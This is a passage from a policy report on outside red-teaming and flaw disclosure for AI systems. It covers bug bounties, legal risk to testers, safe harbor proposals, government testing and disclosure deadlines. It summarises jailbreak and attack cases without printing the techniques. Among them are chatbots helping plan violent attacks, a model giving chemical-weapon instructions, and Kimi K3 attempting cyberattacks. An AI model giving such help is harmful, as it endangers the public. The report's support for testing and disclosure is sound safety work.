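The payment was small for a finding of this severity. After the AI bill, the three researchers were left with at least $3,500, while a thief with the same access might have earned far more. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The timing alone doesn't show that Hacktron's case prompted the increase.

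### What the cases leave out

The public hears about striking successes, such as these four or Amazon's finding on Claude Fable 5, which led to that model being taken offline. These cases prove that outsiders can find serious flaws, but they don't show how much outsiders add, because nobody has published a count of the flaws insiders found first.

Insiders and invited testers find flaws too, usually before the public sees the product. CyberScoop, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI worked with the British government's AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 to test safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The institute had access to unreleased safeguards and to models without safeguards. When such work goes well, the company fixes the flaw before it causes an incident that newspapers would report.

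Companies could supply the missing count by checking each outside report against their own records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that insiders have found 80 flaws and outsiders report 20, of which insiders already knew 12. Outsiders have then added eight. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If the outsiders' 20 are a fair sample of all the flaws, insiders have found 12/20, or 60%, of the total. In general, if insiders find $n_1$ flaws, outsiders find $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

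$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Here the estimate is about 133 flaws, of which 45 are still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method underestimates the total if both groups tend to find the same easy flaws, as they would if they shared blind spots. Even so, a company that published these three numbers would reveal more about the value of outside testing than another dramatic case would.

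Many failed attempts also go unpublished. A researcher who spends a week on a chatbot and gets only refusals has little to write about, and a security firm has little to advertise. If 200 teams attack a system and 20 succeed, the true success rate is 10%. But if 18 of the successful teams publish and only nine of the 180 unsuccessful ones do, two-thirds of the published attempts are successes.

GAO's tests are less exposed to this problem than Hacktron's, because a senator had asked for the study and would get an answer whatever it found. GAO also recorded that its prepared prompts had failed. Another partial exception is a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with CNN. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that they tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, using fake profiles that included minors. According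 to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, eight were willing to help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Because the study gave every chatbot the same scenarios and counted refusals, readers can see that the products differed, which they could not learn from a collection of successful transcripts.

The most serious successes may also be missing. Esvelt withheld the conversations that worried him most, and Relman's agreement keeps the product's name secret. Published cases can therefore exaggerate how often outsiders succeed while understating how dangerous their worst findings are.

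## Are outsiders allowed to test, and does any law require it?

Testing a commercial chatbot without an invitation usually breaks its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed company policies and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around their safeguards. Companies write such terms to deter people who mean harm, but the terms also apply to a microbiologist who wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone spread a disease.

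Often nothing happens to the microbiologist, because the company doesn't notice or doesn't mind. If it reacts, it will probably close the account. It could also sue, and researchers have worried in particular about two American laws, one on computer misuse and one on copyright.

### Account bans

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so others can't check how many cases there were or whether the companies had good reasons.

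In one public case, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney, an image generator, reproduced other people's copyrighted work. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who tried to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened new accounts and finished the project.

Bans can also change what researchers study. Gelei Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on popular chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiments because repeated attempts got their accounts suspended. They did not report trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Researchers can't easily predict which company will object, and those who rely on a single account for several projects could lose access for all of them. Longpre and colleagues heard that some people study milder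 attacks for this reason, but this evidence comes from informal conversations with other researchers, and they acknowledge that their sample excludes anyone who gave up such work.

Nobody can ban a researcher from an open-weight model that runs on the researcher's own computer, which is partly why so much early red-teaming used Meta's Llama models. But testing these models reveals little about the classifiers and monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot.

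### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. It allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. A chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so a customer who sends a forbidden prompt might seem to exceed their access.

Someone who breaks a company's terms of service while using a valid account probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The court held that he did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database and had not entered a part of the computer that was off-limits to him. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer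 off-limits.

A tester whom the company has already banned is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Hacktron's researchers ran a different risk, because the Act clearly covers taking over other people's accounts without permission, and OpenAI's bounty excluded the forum they used. OpenAI paid them, but they could not have been sure beforehand that it would.

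Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, pointed out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it may also leave out much of AI red-teaming. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men is looking for a serious flaw, but not a security flaw in the usual sense.

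The executive order of June 2, 2026 adds some uncertainty. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally, and it makes no exception for good-faith research. Because it covers only access that is already illegal, it should not affect people who just type prompts. Researchers like Hacktron's, who used Claude to find a way into another company's systems, have more reason to get permission first.

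### What the Copyright Office decided

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Congress aimed the section at piracy, but it also applies to people who break a digital lock to study the software behind it. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner requested an exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and academics and industry groups asked the office to extend the proposal to other research on whether AI is trustworthy.

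The office refused. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the reasons, which turn on two definitions in the statute. To circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in ordinary operation, a person needs to apply some information, process or treatment to get in, as with a password. The office applied these definitions to three barriers that researchers had described:

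- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and hacking through it could violate section 1201. But someone who opens a new account after a ban is using a valid password. Most federal district courts to consider the question have held that this is not circumvention, even if the company forbids it.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. These make the user wait and do not require a password or anything like it. A researcher who spaces out requests is obeying the limit.
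- **Safeguards.** A nearly endless variety of prompts will pass through a chatbot's filters, so the filters don't lock anything in the statute's sense. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The office concluded that section 1201 probably didn't apply to this research and that an exemption would accomplish nothing, because the obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. It quoted Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. It also worried that an unnecessary exemption might imply that similar research not covered by the exemption was illegal.

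The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advised on the question, disagreed in part. It thought a jailbreak would count as circumvention if it made a model reveal hidden instructions that its developer had trained it to withhold, and it supported an exemption. It also gave weight to researchers who said that section 1201 discouraged them, whereas the Copyright Office noted that none had identified a project abandoned because of it.

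The Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research, but it called the research valuable and likely noninfringing. Suzy Wilson, an official there, told IPWatchdog for *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about a campaign for legal protection in which the Hacking Policy Council took part, welcomed the office's reasoning because researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite it.

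A court could still read the statute differently, and the office limited its findings to the evidence before it. Its reasoning also does not protect against claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract. Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study a problem unrelated to security, such as bias. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

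By early 2024, several AI companies offered safe harbor to people who looked for ordinary security holes, but it generally didn't cover research into jailbreaks or harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises, which would cover research into any behavior a company's usage policy forbids.

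The first is a *legal* safe harbor, in which the company promises not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues, the company will say that the research was done in good faith. The company's judgment of what counts as good faith is not final.

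The second, a *technical* safe harbor, protects researchers' access. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, and it may not restrict research merely because the results could hurt its interests. It lets people it has banned appeal, and it restores their accounts if it made a mistake. A legal promise alone would not have helped Southen, because Midjourney banned him but did not sue him.

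In return, researchers promise to test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing would break the law. They also promise not to disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they come across such data by accident, they agree to stop, report it and delete their copies.

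The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company must distinguish researchers from attackers when both send it alarming requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. This would let research continue without interruption, but it would help only people whom an institution will vouch for. Alternatively, the company could keep banning suspicious accounts but let an independent reviewer examine appeals. Anyone could use this process, though a wrongly banned researcher would have to wait.

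A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it cannot promise researchers immunity from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even to test it. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to act too. In June 2024 three of them took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), which pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

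### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI was the first company to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries were still unclear.

In January 2026 HackerOne offered its customers a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorized work (HackerOne, 2026). The agreement covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may still need protection from the developer whose model the chatbot uses.

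HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, settles some older disputes in researchers' favor. Under the guide, a company should not decide on its own whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne turns on its safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in every new program, but the AI version is optional. Adopting the AI version also doesn't change what a program covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude the product that a researcher most wants to test.

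HackerOne's launch announcement named no company that had adopted the AI version. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has accepted these terms. The text is mainly a legal safe harbor. It relaxes some terms of service, but the announcement contains no promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network and decides what work to commission from them, which for some may be as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than they need to prove a vulnerability and not to reveal it to others without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

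Smaller companies matter too, because many people use AI through products built on someone else's model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The vendors came from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and included model developers, makers of AI apps and suppliers of tools for training AI. Of the 264, 96 (36%) had no disclosure policy or other reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

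Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

| Vendor's approach | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explains which AI flaws it wants to hear about | 46 | 17% |
| Accepts reports but does not mention AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Rejects reports of AI flaws or has no channel for reports | 103 | 39% |

Even vendors that mentioned AI mostly wanted reports that resembled ordinary security work. Their policies accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers, in 90% of cases and prompt injection in 71%, but harmful output in only 45% and jailbreaks in 27%. Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 publicly reported AI incidents and found that most involved harmful or misleading content, which was among the kinds of flaw that the policies covered least often.

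These figures describe companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. A company with no policy might welcome an email from a researcher, but a researcher deciding whether to start a test can rely only on what the company has written.

### Could attackers claim the same protection?

If a company promises not to punish researchers, an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Motives are hard to check, and even someone with a university post may have bad motives. The Copyright Office also said it would have "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no legal right to use, partly because of the risk of abuse and partly because heavy use of AI systems costs their owners money.

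Longpre and colleagues, drawing on an earlier proposal for research on social media, reply that protection should depend on what people do, which means no one has to prove a motive. For example, two people might each get a chatbot to give the same dangerous answer. One reports it the next day and keeps it confidential, while the other sells it. Both say they were doing research, but only the first followed the rules, so the company can still sue the second.

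This works well for the legal promise, because a company sues after the event, when it can see whether the person reported the flaw. The promise also does little to weaken deterrence, because a person planning a biological attack is unlikely to abandon the plan for fear of being sued over a chatbot's terms of service.

Judging testers by their conduct works less well for the technical promise not to block their accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are arriving. At that point an honest tester has not yet reported anything, and his account looks the same as an attacker's. If the company leaves both open, the attacker may get what he needs before anyone can judge his conduct. An appeals process avoids most of this problem because the account stays closed during the review. Providing access through a university that knows its researchers also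 avoids most of it. Longpre and colleagues did not ask companies to promise never to interrupt anyone who claims to be testing, which would be reckless.

An attacker could also follow every rule, report the flaw and keep the model's answer. For most flaws this hardly matters, since the company can fix the problem. With biological weapons, a single useful answer might be enough to do harm, which is a reason to set stricter conditions for testing that subject than for testing bias or bad medical advice.

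### What laws and pledges require

Permission to test has limited use if the company can refuse to show outsiders anything beyond the finished product. Governments and companies have proposed several measures on outside testing, but few would help a researcher with no connection to either.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | Do results have to be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In effect; companies choose whether to sign | Qualified outside evaluators, some of whom can apply | Companies publish summaries where necessary; evaluators may publish findings |
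| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | In effect; companies choose whether to take part | The government, then partners it helps to select | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Left largely to the signatories | No; signatories promise alerts about serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Independent auditors | Transparency reports, though perhaps not full audits |
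| Dario Amodei's proposals | Ideas for US legislation | Outside testers and evaluators placed inside companies | Not settled |

Europe has come closest to requiring outside testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but the testers need not be outsiders. Companies can sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine these models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them.

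The code also contains something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those in the proposal. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would make a serious risk worse. This right to publish is stronger than any in the American measures, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted. Meta declined to sign the code.

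The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much narrower. Signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, it directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license.

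The White House's voluntary AI testing framework focuses on cyberattacks, which leaves out the weapons that cause the most concern about published flaws, and its rules for taking part are secret. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the tests or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still had not released them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

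The FRONTIER Act would legally require some outside review. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the developer's size. OpenAI supports the bill's outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

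An auditor works under set terms and usually sees confidential material, so audits could find flaws that no member of the public would. But audits would not protect a microbiologist who tests with an ordinary account. The bill also calls for transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) noted in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but a company can report on its safety work without publishing everything an auditor found. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other lawmakers want the government to do more of the testing. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

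The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 is a declaration with no legal force. Its signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate". A company could keep that promise by hiring one evaluator and publishing nothing. The Next Web reported that month that the declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

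In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for laws that would place evaluators inside frontier AI companies, let the government block dangerous training, and require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing. Evaluators inside a company could have some of the access that its staff have, but somebody would have to select them, and the public would learn only what the law or the company allowed them to reveal. These proposals would not prevent a company from banning Southen.

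### Did officials stop CAISI from publishing?

Government testers can inform the public only if they are free to publish. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing would take place in classified environments.

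On June 9 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. They linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the statement Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

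Members of both parties took the report seriously. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's new role in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and another official, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that Americans had learned about security weaknesses in Chinese models this way. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. Both letters cite the Journal, so they don't independently confirm that anyone gave the instruction.

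CAISI also published at least one assessment after the reported order. In July, it and the UK's AI Security Institute released preliminary findings on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. So either the pause was not total or officials made an exception for a foreign model. Khanna's letter suggests CAISI had become more selective even about Chinese models, since it had reportedly stopped publishing on their censorship and propaganda.

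By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Only unnamed sources have described an order to stop publishing, but the center's public reports did largely stop after the date those sources gave.

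## Who should be told about a flaw, and when?

Software security researchers have argued for decades about who should hear of a flaw first, and most proposals for AI start from the compromise they reached.

### The compromise in software security

Companies that sell software have often preferred secrecy. Attackers can't use a flaw they don't know about, and customers who hear of one usually can't repair it themselves. Supporters of full disclosure answer that customers can at least switch the product off, and that a company has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw nobody will hear about. They also doubt that secrecy keeps attackers from learning about flaws. Google (2015) defended publication deadlines by arguing that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so when a defender finds a flaw in a prominent product, attackers often already know about it.

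Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor (the company responsible for the software) gets time to fix the flaw, and the researcher keeps the right to publish. There are usually four steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw exists and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor writes a fix, tests it and releases it to customers.
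4. The researcher publishes the details, either after the fix or when a deadline passes.

If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can handle these steps for all of them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says this arrangement prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely. US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

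In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a typical set of deadlines. Vendors had 90 days to release a fix. If they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that customers had time to install it. If there was no fix by then, the team published on day 90. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortened the 90 days to seven if attackers were already using the flaw.

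In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of partial disclosure (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but keep the technical details secret. The public would then know that the vendor had a flaw to fix, and attackers would learn little beyond which product to examine.

### Does the threat of publication get flaws fixed?

A vendor pays for a fix, but its customers suffer much of the damage if an attacker gets in first, so the vendor may put the work off. A publication deadline discourages delay, because after publication the customers will know that the vendor left them exposed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this mathematically, with a planner who sets the deadline in the public interest and a vendor that reacts to it. The deadline affects the quality of the fix as well as its speed, so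 a shorter deadline isn't always better.

Project Zero's figures (Schoen, 2022) cover 376 flaws that the team reported to vendors under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. Of the 346 fixes that Schoen timed, 84% came within 90 days and another 10% within a two-week grace period. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021.

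Vendors can evidently meet a deadline most of the time. But the figures include no flaws reported without a deadline, so we can't tell from them how much the deadline helped. Schoen acknowledges that Project Zero's reports may get unusually fast attention because vendors know the team will publish and because they trust its work. Only the first reason would support the case for deadlines.

Comparing public and private reports would be more direct, but it is easy to get wrong. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied fixes for flaws from the early 2000s, and Longpre and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that disclosure greatly accelerates fixes. But Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyzes the data, found that in the raw figures vendors fixed flaws sooner when nobody else knew about them. The post suggests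 this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix on average, but only about 13% longer if they were severe. This conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of the statistical model's output. The model estimates the rate at which vendors release fixes, so the positive average effect calculated for private reporting would mean faster fixes. The model also explains little of the variation, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the original study.

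Vendors sometimes fix privately reported flaws quickly. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attack that succeeded about 50% of the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A vendor may pay less attention to a stranger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that when Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was an automatic reply.

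### Alt Security's unfixed flaws

A case from November 2026 seems to show that publicizing flaws gets them fixed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the cybersecurity firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other programs. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix. The firm attributed these ordinary security holes mainly to how developers had used the standard, and it did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

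Under coordinated disclosure, researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish. The fixes may therefore have led to the publicity, so we cannot conclude that the publicity caused the fixes. One of the five flaws was in software from Amazon Web Services, which confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on October 27 and told users to upgrade. This suggests that a fix was already available. If a firm reported 50 flaws privately, vendors fixed five of them, and the firm published only those five, all of its public flaws would have fixes and none of its private ones would, even though publicity had no effect.

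The public and private flaws may differ in other ways. Amazon has far more security staff than a volunteer who maintains a small tool. Some of the private reports may have been recent, since the researchers used AI to speed up their search, which one of them said took three days. To rule out these explanations, Alt Security would have to release the dates on which it reported and published each flaw, and the date of each fix.

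Developers may have too many flaws to fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, by one researcher's count, the program had led to only 217 fixes after seven months, although it had reported thousands of flaws. If developers can't keep up, publishing more of these flaws would expose users without producing many more fixes.

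### Shorter deadlines

Despite the backlog, security teams are shortening their deadlines. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. AI also lets attackers study a fix and work out almost immediately how to attack customers who haven't installed it, so Project Zero no longer sees much value in keeping the details secret for another 30 days.

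Google Project Zero will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). This deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

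Anthropic also finds flaws in other organizations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time those organizations have to fix a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change takes effect in 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

Haste can also do harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed during 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggested that rushed fixes were breaking systems.

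Anthropic sets no such deadline for itself in its bounty program for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants need the company's consent to disclose even resolved jailbreaks. This restriction looks inconsistent with giving other vendors 30 days, but jailbreaks differ from software bugs in ways that affect how long secrecy makes sense.

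### How AI flaws differ

Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or its safety classifier, but this may not fully fix the flaw and may block legitimate requests more often. Piao and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work and that disclosure programs are the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

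If fixes are slow or partial, a jailbreak may still work when the disclosure deadline passes. That is a reason to wait longer and publish less technical detail, but not to hide the flaw's existence. For example, a biologist who loses access because of a stricter classifier has an interest in knowing why.

Unlike most software vendors, developers who run models on their own computers can update the model for everyone at once. Users don't have to install anything, so there is less reason to delay publication once a flaw is fixed. However, Longpre and colleagues note that users may not know which version they are using and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after an update. Outsiders may then have to trust the company that the fix works, unless the company publishes its test results.

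The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Vendors of ordinary software can also share a flaw, but they can check whether their products contain the faulty component. An AI developer has to try the jailbreak on its own model, which it can't do unless someone tells it about the jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. This favors telling other developers more, but telling the public less until most developers have responded.

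Telling more organizations about a flaw also makes a leak more likely. If ten organizations know about a jailbreak and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The slowest developer to fix the flaw could delay publication for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement to share information about flaws among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use it.

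Results also vary from run to run. If a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts, a developer that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, and might then wrongly dismiss the report. Checking a fix takes even more attempts. To be 95% confident that a retrained model fails less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 attempts without a failure.

Longpre and Appel recommend that researchers state how often the bad output appears. Because outputs vary, researchers have reason to give the developer more detail, including the exact version and the number of attempts. They also have reason to publish failure rates, because the public can learn little from a single shocking answer about how often the problem occurs. Researchers can do both without publishing the prompts.

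The usual case for delaying disclosure is weaker for open-weight models, because giving the developer 90 days to fix a flaw does not fix the copies already in circulation. An early warning that the safeguards fail would let businesses add their own and let governments prepare for misuse.

Publishing the details of a technique is harder to justify than disclosing that the flaw exists, because old copies of an open-weight model will stay vulnerable and the same technique might work on commercial chatbots. If people can already remove the safeguards by retraining the model, a published jailbreak adds little to what they can do with that model, but it could still help someone attack a different one. When a model's weights are open, there is therefore a stronger case for telling the public sooner that a flaw exists and for keeping dangerous details secret for longer.

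### One report for many recipients

Even a researcher who wants to follow the rules may not know where to send a report. For FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems run by developers, security organizations and groups that collect reports of AI failures. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations.

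| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organizations | Public disclosure | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google's AI reward program | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content form | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
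| CISA | No | Yes | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | No | No | Yes | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC repository | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD framework | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

Only Anthropic's form and the CERT Coordination Center's offer all three options, and a company that offers an option may not use it much. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn five companies may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

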